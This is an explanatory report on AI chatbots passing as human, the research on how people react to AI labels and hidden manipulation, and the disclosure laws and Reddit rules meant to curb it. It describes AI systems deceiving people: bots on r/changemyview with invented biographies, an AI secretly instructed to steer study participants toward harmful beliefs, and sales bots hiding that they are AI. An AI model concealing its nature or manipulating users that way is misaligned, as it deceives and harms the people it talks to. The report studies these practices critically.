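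One compromise is to require a chatbot to answer truthfully about whether it is an AI only when a user asks directly. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) defines a direct question as one about AI identity that needs no further inference, such as "Are you an AI?" or "Are you a human?" This compromise is meant to preserve immersive role-play while letting users find out the truth when they need it.

The rule would not help most of the people in *RealityTest*, who did not ask directly. Extending it to indirect questions would interrupt role-play more often. Someone who asks "Are you married?" may be trying to find out whether a dating match is real, or may be chatting with a fictional character. Gros and colleagues excluded questions such as "are you a mother?" and "do you have feelings?" from their set of direct questions, partly because deciding which qualities belong only to humans requires a moral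 judgment.

Diep's results suggest that a model can often keep a role and still be honest about what it is. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised the disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12.4%. The specific instruction did not work for every model, and it depends on whoever writes the role choosing to include it, which a fraudster would not do.

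## What people do after learning that AI was hidden from them

When people learn that an AI system wrote messages they thought came from a human, their loss depends first on what they wanted from the exchange. Someone who asked a stranger how to reset a router still has working instructions, but a person who spent a week confiding in a new friend, as the participants in the WhatsApp experiment did, has lost that friend.

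### Goals that need a human partner

Sometimes people need only a correct answer. They can judge a translation, a train time or a piece of code without knowing who produced it. Learning later that AI produced it is a reason to check it more carefully, but does not change whether it is correct.

The value of testimony depends on who gives it. Once readers learn that the surrogate mother on r/changemyview never existed, they can no longer treat her story as evidence about surrogacy.

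People disagree about whether being understood requires a human, just as they disagree about whether psychotherapy does. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, contrast the view that AI's sympathy is fake with the view that what matters is whether the person feels comforted. On the second view, learning that the comfort came from a hidden chatbot should not make it less valuable.

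### The same message under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 people, that varied only who participants thought had written a message. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

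Whether a reply was labeled as human or AI mattered most for replies that expressed shared feelings or care. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated replies that only showed understanding of their situation almost the same under either label. This makes sense because a program can describe someone's grief accurately, but most people doubt that it grieves with them. Many participants chose to wait for a human rather than get an AI reply at once, and some waited just to have a human read their story without replying.

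*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that believing a message came from AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the benefit of AI's writing and the drawback of the AI label roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by humans and AI, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

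People also rate medical advice lower when they believe AI was involved. In the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human using AI. They rated advice with the AI label as less empathic and less reliable than advice with the human label, both by a little under 0.3 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand. Advice labelled as coming from a human using AI was rated no better than advice labelled as coming from AI alone, so a doctor who mentions using AI may be rated as low as a chatbot.

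Some experiments find no clear discount. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people advice for a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by humans and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no reliable difference. That may be because the label was easy to miss. The researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants because they could not recall it.

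The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page. The table shows the average ratings out of 5 for the two qualities where the label made a reliable difference.

| Rating | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.91 | 3.60 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.41 | 3.08 |

Readers rated the quality of advice actually written by GPT-4 at 4.05 and advice written by humans at 3.46, a gap almost twice as large as the one the label produced. The lower score for emotional empathy may not reflect prejudice. Participants were asked whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences, and people who think the author is an AI have good reason to answer no. The participants were also onlookers, and somebody going through a break-up might care more about who is replying.

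Labels matter least when a message persuades by giving reasons. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was about one point smaller when people were told that an expert AI model wrote the message than when they were told a human policy expert did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label also did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

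People can also dislike an AI source and still be persuaded by it. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants considered a chatbot labelled AI less neutral than one labelled human, by about half a standard deviation, but the conversations still weakened their conspiracy beliefs.

Despite these results, labels might still have made a difference on r/changemyview. Gallegos and colleagues used factual messages about little-discussed policies, with the errors corrected, and they suggest that a label might matter more if AI imitated personal appeals. A reader who saw an "AI" label on a story about surviving abuse would know that the story was invented.

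In nearly all these experiments, people also saw the label before or along with the message. The experiments therefore measure how much less people value support when they know it comes from an AI, which may differ from how they feel when they find out later. Someone who finds out later may keep some of the comfort they already felt, but may also feel betrayed, which a label at the start would have prevented.

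### Wanting a human and knowingly getting an AI

Some of the disappointment may come from wanting a human and getting an AI, and some from having been misled. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) help to separate the two in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner and told them which kind it was. Each conversation lasted five minutes.

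People who had chosen AI and got it rated the conversation higher than people who talked to a human. Among those who had wanted a human, the AI had no reliable advantage, except on satisfaction. Another language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic in both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received them.

Even so, talking to an AI made people more likely to choose one in future, including those who had originally wanted a human. After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one over a human stranger for a future emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. This suggests that people who feel cheated when they discover a hidden chatbot may object more to the concealment than to the chatbot. However, the human partners were strangers with no particular skill at listening, and someone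 who had expected a therapist might react quite differently.

Preferences also vary with how researchers ask. About two thirds of the people in Shi and colleagues' two conversation experiments initially chose AI. In three of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants chose a reply from a human 57% to 62% of the time, although they rated the AI replies they received more highly. Wenger and colleagues' participants were choosing a single written reply, and Shi and colleagues suspect that a live conversation makes people worry more about a stranger judging them. An operator therefore can't assume that users who enjoyed an AI's messages would have been happy with AI, since many of them would still have picked a human.

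### Admitting AI use and being caught

People may also learn that someone they deal with has used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how this affects trust, with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. Participants judged someone who either had or had not disclosed using AI for a task, with tasks ranging from writing and analysis to art.

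In every experiment, people trusted those who disclosed their AI use less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples:

| Who used AI | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Trust declined even when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its work. It declined whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate also lost trust, but less.

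Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector, than when the person admitted it. An admission shows honesty, which partly offsets whatever people dislike about the AI use. Someone exposed by others gets no such credit and also appears to have had something to hide.

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust through legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting in line with accepted standards. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they write that people still expect human effort in writing, thinking and innovating, so work seems less legitimate when AI has done part of it. Three of the experiments tested and supported this explanation. A general dislike of algorithms could not fully explain the loss. If the legitimacy explanation is right, the loss should shrink as AI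 use becomes normal, though nobody yet knows whether it will.

Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosing AI use may be the better policy because people lose trust in someone caught hiding it. For someone who cares only about their own reputation, the better choice depends on how likely they are to be caught. As a made-up example, suppose a client's trust in a designer would fall by 20 points if the designer disclosed using AI, and by 30 if the client found out another way. Staying silent would then lose less trust on average if the chance of exposure were below two in three. This calculation leaves out the client's interest in knowing, which doesn't depend on the chance of exposure.

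Other experiments find smaller losses. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, participants read messages from other players and decided how many points to entrust to them. They gave only slightly fewer points to players who had used AI to help write their messages, and telling participants about the AI made no meaningful difference. The size of the penalty probably depends on whether people think human work was part of what they agreed to. Players in a game may care little about effort, whereas a client who hires a designer is partly paying for the designer's effort.

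All 13 of Schilke and Reimann's experiments concern trust in a person or organisation that used AI. A professor who lets AI grade essays, for example, is a real person whom students can trust less and complain to. When a bot poses as a person, no such person exists. Someone who learns that "Emilie" is a chatbot and not a psychiatrist has to direct their distrust at something else, such as the company that runs the chatbot, AI in general or strangers online.

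The order of the losses probably also applies to the company or person behind a bot. Passing off software as a human violates people's expectations more seriously than using AI to polish a letter, so whoever is caught doing it should lose at least some of the trust that an honest label would have kept. The members of r/changemyview, for instance, directed much of their anger at the researchers. But the 16% to 20% figures do not carry over, and there is no good reason to expect the loss from a fake friend to be similar in size to the loss from an AI-graded essay.

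### Learning about a hidden aim

An AI system can also deceive people who know it is an AI, by hiding what it is steering them towards. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied how people respond when they learn about this hidden steering. They had 488 people ask an AI for advice on a topic such as data privacy or overwork, after secretly instructing it to steer each person towards a harmful belief or decision. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards risky choices.

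About half of the participants, 238 people, used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then marked replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click on a reply to see the wording, the tactic and the aim it might serve. The other 250 used the same chatbot without any warnings.

The warnings protected people fairly well. On a 100-point scale, participants without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, while those with warnings moved 3.3 points. The warnings also lowered trust in the AI. Participants with warnings rated their agreement that it had good intentions at 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 for those without. Ratings of how ethical it was fell by 1.8 points, and ratings of how capable it was fell by 1.0. The warnings seem to have made people doubt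 the AI's honesty more than its competence.

Smith and colleagues stress that many participants kept cooperating with the AI despite the warnings, citing the roughly 40% of participants' messages that showed no resistance. That figure probably makes the warnings look less effective than they were. Participants sent about eight messages each, and the first warning appeared only after the AI's third reply, so more than a third of the messages may have come before any warning.

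At the end of the study, the researchers told all participants that they had instructed the AI to manipulate them, and revealed its aim. Among participants who had received no warnings, the intention to act on the AI's advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 out of 7. This drop is modest given that they had just learned of the manipulation, and some may still have thought parts of the advice were sound. Smith and colleagues did not measure the belief again after the debriefing, so it is unclear whether the 15-point shift went away once people knew its cause.

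Participants also rated AI assistants in general, before the conversation and after the debriefing. The table shows their average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about AI assistants | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 to 5.04 | 5.22 to 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 to 4.54 | 4.61 to 4.18 |
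| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 to 4.52 | 4.83 to 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 to 2.99 | 3.47 to 3.07 |

Every average fell, and every drop was statistically significant except the one from 4.60 to 4.54. Both groups lost the most faith in the honesty of AI assistants, which fits what they had just learned in the debriefing. They were judging AI assistants in general by one that researchers had deliberately corrupted.

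Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent "eroded general AI trust regardless of disclosure condition". Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so it can't show how far trust would have fallen with an honest one. Ten minutes of mediocre advice, or answering the same questions again in a study that was obviously about trust, might lower people's opinion of AI assistants. The debriefing could also have caused the whole fall, in which case people who never learned that the AI was manipulative would trust AI as much as before.

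The missing group also leaves open whether people learned to recognise manipulation or just to distrust anything with a warning. Testing this would require an honest AI with false warnings attached. If people distrusted it just as much, a faulty warning system could harm honest products. This is a practical worry because DISARM took its warnings from the AI's own record of the tactics it planned to use, and when the researchers had a language model look for manipulation in the text alone, it barely agreed with human judges.

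### Why operators hide bots anyway

Companies have a strong reason to hide AI despite the damage exposure can do, because hiding it can increase sales. *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When customers did not know it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

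When customers didn't know it was a bot, the software sold as much as the company's good salespeople. For every 100 sales it made that way, the same software would have made about 20 if openly identified as a bot, and inexperienced workers would have made about 25. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended calls sooner, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Disclosing later in the process reduced the loss. This gives companies an awkward incentive to delay disclosure, since they can tell the truth and still keep much of the benefit of concealment. A customer who finds out after coming to like the caller has already formed an impression that an earlier notice might have prevented.

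Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated more with bots they believed were human. The researchers called this a "transparency–efficiency tradeoff" in their paper's title, and recent work on the same game, such as *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), still cites the paper.

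Later findings on cooperation are more mixed. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a research review, reports that a few hidden bots that always cooperate can make a group more cooperative, because people copy cooperative neighbours. Groups with openly identified bots did no better than all-human groups. In another experiment, however, hidden bots didn't increase cooperation, but a single openly identified bot did, by suggesting that players connect with cooperators and drop cheats.

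The 2019 sales figure is also old. The chatbot followed a rigid script, and most of the customers must have had little experience talking to AI. Luo and colleagues found that customers with prior AI experience reacted less badly, so the effect on sales may well be smaller now that more than a billion people use AI. It probably hasn't disappeared, because people still discount medical advice and sympathy when they are labeled as coming from AI.

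The experiment also measured only what the company gained by hiding the AI, not how customers felt about the company if they later learned that the caller was a machine. A sales manager sees the extra purchases immediately, but any loss of trust comes later and may partly affect other companies whose callers are human.

### What suspicion costs honest people

Once people know that bots have posed as humans, they may start looking for signs of a bot in everything they read. As an invented example, suppose that a certain phrase appears in 30% of bot comments and 5% of human comments. The chance that a comment with this phrase came from a bot depends heavily on how common bots are, as the table shows for 1,000 comments.

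| | If 2% are from bots | If 20% are from bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bot comments | 20 | 200 |
| Bot comments with the phrase | 6 | 60 |
| Human comments | 980 | 800 |
| Human comments with the phrase | 49 | 40 |
| Chance that a comment with the phrase is from a bot | 6 in 55, or 11% | 60 in 100, or 60% |

A reader who thinks that 2% of commenters are bots should therefore assume that a comment with the phrase is probably human. If news of a hidden experiment raises that estimate to 20%, the same comment now looks more likely to be from a bot, even though the person who wrote it has done nothing differently. If the true share is still 2%, the reader is now suspicious of 55 comments in every 1,000, and people wrote 49 of them.

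This suspicion can harm honest people even if nobody accuses them. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who suspected that AI had helped with a reply labelled as human found it less empathic and supportive. Their suspicion was correct, since AI had written the replies, and they may have suspected AI because the reply felt cold. But a careful message that a friend spent an hour writing could presumably also seem less empathic if the reader suspected AI. In the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warned that sincerity may begin to disappear as people come to assume that AI writes every message.

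Suspicion is more reasonable when it rests on evidence about how common bots are. The Zurich researchers' accounts posted about 0.2% of each day's comments on r/changemyview. If those had been the only bots, a comment with the phrase would have had only about a 1% chance of coming from one. But members learned about these accounts only because the researchers came forward, and other people running bots may never have confessed. That justifies an estimate higher than 0.2%, but it doesn't support any particular figure, let alone the belief that most commenters are bots.

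It also matters how much more often a sign appears with AI than without it. In the invented example, the phrase is six times as common among bots as among humans, which makes it a better guide than most people's instincts. In the LinkedIn experiment, readers suspected AI only about twice as often in rewritten posts as in originals. If 20% of posts involved AI, a post that such a reader suspected would have only about a one in three chance of involving it.

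How strong a suspicion must be to justify acting on it also depends on the action. If an online friend asks for $1,000 and checking who they are would take $20 worth of time, checking is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 2%. The 11% in the first case is therefore ample reason to make a phone call. Publicly accusing a stranger of being a bot needs much stronger grounds. If wrongly accusing a human is four times as bad as letting a bot pass, an accusation is justified only when the chance that the stranger is a bot is above 80%, so the 60% in the second case is not enough.

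Readers can often protect themselves by checking sources, without deciding whether a human wrote the text. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a small study, 40 people read news articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Both kinds of notice led them to check sources more often, but only the detailed one lowered their trust. Checking a source is a sensible response to doubt because it does little harm to an honest writer.

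Checking sources does not help with personal testimony, which usually has none. A real abuse survivor who tells her story in a forum can offer only her word, and readers may reasonably give it less weight after learning that a few other survivors were invented.

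## Laws and platform rules that make bots identify themselves

Readers who cannot reliably recognise bots often doubt honest strangers. Disclosure rules make whoever builds or runs a bot responsible for identifying it. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws, and Reddit introduced its own rules in March 2026. The laws have large gaps, and most would not apply to a secret bot that argues about politics in a forum.

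### What the laws require

The first bot law in the United States took effect in California on 1 July 2019, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to mislead someone in the state about a bot's artificial identity online, but only if whoever uses the bot also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Read literally, this lets a shop pass off its sales bot as human if the bot tells the truth about the goods.

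The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test. The test could fail to protect someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, because an operator could argue that a reasonable person would have understood the on-screen notices even if he did not.

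The New York State Legislature's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and then at least every three hours. The requirement applies even when users obviously know already.

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. It must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A deployer uses an AI system for something other than personal, non-professional activity. It must label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Article 50*.

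The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets "obvious" narrowly in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The exception applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot open to the public does not. Providers must also make sure that a system discloses what it is when a user asks or seems confused. The California and New York laws do not specifically require a truthful answer to a user who asks, as Wongbandue did several times. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

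| Law | Who must tell whom | When | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | People using bots to deceive others over a sale or a vote must tell those they contact | No set time | Bots used for any other purpose | None of its own |
| California, 2025 | Companion chatbot operators must tell users | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with reminders every three hours | Customer service bots, some game characters, simple smart speakers | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
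| New York, 2025 | AI companion operators must tell users | At the start (no more than once a day) and every three hours | Customer service bots, productivity tools | Up to $15,000 per day |
| EU, interactive systems | Providers must tell people who interact with the system | By the first interaction | Obvious AI, law enforcement | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, public-interest text | Deployers must tell readers | By first exposure | Human review with editorial responsibility, law enforcement | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

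No authority seems to have announced a penalty under any of these laws. Article 50 is only four months old, but California's first law has been in force for more than seven years. One likely reason is that the California law has no express enforcement mechanism. Lawmakers tried to add one with a bill described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). Prosecutors might still be able to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

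Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, under the New York State Legislature's *Enforcement* (2025). Users cannot sue, according to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*. In the EU, national authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

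### A political account that sells nothing

Suppose an AI writes and posts every comment from an account in a public forum, where it argues about politics, claims to be a retired nurse and sells nothing. The Zurich researchers ran accounts much like this one on r/changemyview.

California's 2019 law would apply only if the operator wanted to influence a vote in an election. Urging Californians to reject a ballot measure would probably count, and the invented career in nursing would help show an intent to deceive readers about the content. Arguing that rent control does not work when no vote on it is coming up probably would not count, even if the comments gradually changed how people voted.

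Neither companion law would apply to an account that replies once to each stranger. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal conversation. Such an account does none of these things, and it would also be hard to describe as a "companion chatbot" under California's law.

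Article 50 comes closest. The European Commission lists "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems that must identify themselves, so the bot's provider would have to build in disclosure. The account's comments also meet the conditions for mandatory labelling, because they are public, express opinions and concern politics. The forum's owner does not have to label them, because a platform that only hosts other people's AI text is not a deployer.

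A paid political consultancy would have to label the comments, and so would a foreign influence operation aimed at EU readers, although authorities would struggle to collect a fine from the foreign operation. A private person who runs the account as a hobby would not have to, because the labelling duty excludes purely personal activity.

An earlier draft of the guidelines was stricter about hobbyists. According to Conventus Law, it denied the personal exemption to activities that affect public discourse, such as sharing a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The final version lists personal deepfakes shared on social media as an example of exempt use. A hobbyist's bot should still identify itself if its provider has complied with the law, but the hobbyist may be able to turn this off with a one-sentence instruction, as the researchers did in *RealityTest*.

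Researchers may be exempt too. The AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can distinguish spoken AI from humans. A team could therefore probably repeat the Zurich experiment in the EU without breaching Article 50, though it would still have to follow data protection law and research ethics rules.

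An operator might also claim the exception for human review. The Zurich researchers said they had checked every comment, but they were looking for harmful content. The Commission expects reviewers to check facts, and a false biography would fail an honest fact-check. It also expects somebody to take editorial responsibility under a publicly available name or job title, which the operator of a secret account would be unlikely to want to do.

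### California's attempt to cover every bot

AB 410 would have closed the gap in California. With the amendments its author agreed to in 2025, the bill covered any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever the bot's purpose. The bot would have had to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. State and local prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

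The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Bland AI, a company selling a customer service bot, to illustrate the need for truthful answers. In a 2024 test by the magazine *Wired*, the bot agreed to call a dermatology patient without letting her know it was an AI.

The bill would have covered the fake nurse, but its author had also agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight, so an operator who glanced at each comment before posting it might have been exempt. A state Senate committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

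Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, opposed the bill partly to protect anonymity. It argued that people use aliases to avoid harassment or losing their jobs, and that whistleblowers may one day use bots to publish what they know. This objection is weak against a label that only identifies an account as a bot, since the label does not reveal who runs it. It is stronger against the Commission's guidelines, under which AI agents should also disclose the person they are acting for, because a whistleblower's bot that did so would expose the whistleblower.

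The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that requiring every bot, even harmless ones, to identify itself would violate the constitutional right to free speech. The committee's staff replied that a bot could still express any opinion, and that courts usually judge disclosure rules less strictly than other limits on speech. They also argued that a language model's output is less closely tied to a human speaker than prewritten answers are. But they conceded that a bot closely tuned to one person's message might be protected by that person's free speech rights. Many political bots would fit this description, so a law broad enough to cover the fake nurse could be especially open to challenge.

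### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its new rules on 25 March 2026. Social Media Today traces them to the anger over the Zurich experiment. PPC Land (2026) describes four measures:

- Accounts that use automation in permitted ways carry an [App] label, and developers can register to receive it.
- Reddit keeps removing spam and harmful bots.
- An account that behaves suspiciously may have to confirm that there is a human behind it, and Reddit may restrict it if it cannot.
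- Users get easier ways to report suspected bots.

The labels began to appear on account profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

Reddit's rules are easier to apply to the fake nurse than any of the laws. Reddit only has to suspect that the account is automated and ask for proof that a human runs it. It does not have to show that the account sells something, or that its operator wants to influence an election or deceive anyone.

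Reddit also said that it removes about 100,000 accounts a day. These removals are part of a long-standing operation, not a result of the new policy. The figure is also a poor guide to how well Reddit catches bots, because nobody knows how many it misses. Its filters caught most of the Zurich researchers' accounts, but those were a small set run by one team.

Reddit does not seem to have published how many accounts it has labelled, checked or restricted since March. Without those figures, or an independent count of hidden bots before and after, it is impossible to tell how well the policy is working.

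### What a human check proves

Reddit wants to confirm that users are human without learning their names. It is starting with passkeys and Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a login credential that its owner typically unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Using one suggests that a person was present, but the same person could use passkeys to verify many accounts.

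Reddit is also considering World ID, a biometric service that can show that a user is a distinct individual without revealing their name. Huffman thinks the internet needs services like this, in which account information and identity "never mix". He considers government identity documents the least private option, and Reddit plans to use them only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

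None of these checks shows who wrote a comment or whether the writer's biography is true. A verified person can paste in text from a chatbot, or could let software take over the account after passing the check. Huffman accepts pasted chatbot text. He expects AI writing to be part of how people communicate, "albeit annoying", and lets each forum set its own rules about it.

The Zurich researchers were real people, so they could presumably have passed a passkey check for all 34 accounts. A check for distinct individuals, combined with a limit of one Reddit account per person, would have been a bigger obstacle because the researchers would have needed 34 willing people. Neither check would have stopped a male researcher from posing as a surrogate mother.

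The checks also worry users who value anonymity. PPC Land reports that several threatened to leave if Reddit ever made identity checks compulsory. Reddit says outside services will do the checking, so Reddit never sees a user's identity and the service never sees the username. This addresses much of the objection, although users have to trust both companies to keep the information separate.

Mistaken suspicions are harder to deal with. Someone whom Reddit wrongly suspects of being a bot may have to choose between a biometric check and a restricted account. One user said she lost an Instagram account after a similar mistake and couldn't get it back, even after sending videos of herself. Reddit also plans to treat other users' comments about suspected bots as evidence, so hostile users could target people with unpopular views by calling them bots. Huffman's announcement didn't describe a specific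 safeguard against this.

### Awards from an openly labelled bot

Labels could also change how people respond to harmless bots. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026, before the new rules. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and randomly gave most of them an award, a $1 badge that appears below a post.

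The award came either from an account that looked human or from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The accompanying short message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. These combinations made eight types of award, and a ninth group received nothing.

The bot's lottery awards seemed to backfire. In the next 12 hours, people who received one wrote fewer posts and comments than people who received nothing. They also wrote fewer words in total, in a less positive tone. The bot's other three messages had no such effect.

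This result is fragile. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons they made but reported uncorrected figures. The strongest finding, on the number of words, had a 0.9% probability of arising by chance. Even that finding would not be statistically significant after correcting only for the eight comparisons with the group that received nothing, which would require a probability of about 0.6% or less.

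The experiment also provides little evidence that labels put people off. The best test of the label compares lottery awards from the bot with lottery awards from the apparent human, because both came with the same explanation. Oda and colleagues report no reliable difference in how much the two groups wrote. People may have disliked learning that their award was random, or the whole effect may be chance. The bot's praise did no measurable harm, so a label need not make a bot unwelcome, at least when it does something as minor as giving an award.

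The difference was clearer in private messages, where recipients were more likely to reply to the apparent human than to the bot, usually to say thanks. Oda and colleagues conclude that labels are essential because people treat those they believe to be human differently. Their evidence supports this for gratitude, since people would thank an unlabelled bot in the belief that it was a person. It does not establish their other suggestion, that labels increase trust in a forum.

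### Whether only honest operators comply

The most serious objection to disclosure rules is that they hurt honest operators while deceivers ignore them. Luo and colleagues' sales experiment showed that disclosure can greatly reduce sales. An operator willing to present a chatbot as a human nurse is unlikely to label it as software.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that "bad actors likely would not disclose", but argued that labels on other bots would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. Labels could also make people less careful, because those who get used to seeing them may assume that any account without one is human.

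Suppose 200 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are bots, and their operators agree to label 150 of them. Of the 850 accounts without labels, 50 are bots, or about 6%. Readers are right to trust an unlabelled account more than they did before labelling, when any account had a 20% chance of being a bot. But a reader who assumes every unlabelled account is human will be wrong about those 50, which probably include most of the bots whose operators have something to hide.

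Penalties work better when the operator is an identifiable company that can pay them. A companion operator that gave no notices in New York for a year could face a penalty of almost $5.5 million. But the deterrent depends on the chance of being caught. If that chance were one in a hundred, the expected penalty would be about $55,000, which a large company might accept as a business expense.

A properly enforced law can also help honest companies. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that labels its sales bot may lose customers to a rival that hides one. Requiring every company to disclose removes that advantage. Some customers will still choose a company with human staff, but they will do so with accurate information. None of the four American and European laws fully achieves this for sales, because California's 2019 law is too narrow, the companion laws exclude customer service bots, and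 Article 50 is too new to judge.

Exposure also reduces trust more than disclosure does, as Schilke and Reimann found, so a bank or a university has a reason to be open even if a fine is unlikely. The fake nurse's operator has almost no such reason, because exposure would destroy only an invented reputation, and the operator could create another account the same day.

Only detection by the platform is much use against operators who won't disclose their bots, because it does not rely on their honesty. Making accounts harder to replace would also help. After Reddit let users hide their posting history, moderators reported that bot farms were taking advantage of the feature, and one suggested that accounts should be at least a year old before they can hide their history.

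Article 50 may eventually make detection easier too, because it requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A determined operator could still look for a model that doesn't add the marks, or have another program rewrite the text.

For now, an account that behaves modestly can last a long time. Reddit shadow-banned two of Oda and colleagues' apparently human accounts about six months after the awards began, but the others carried on undisturbed. The researchers acknowledge that the accounts were a mild form of deception. The recipients had not consented to the experiment.
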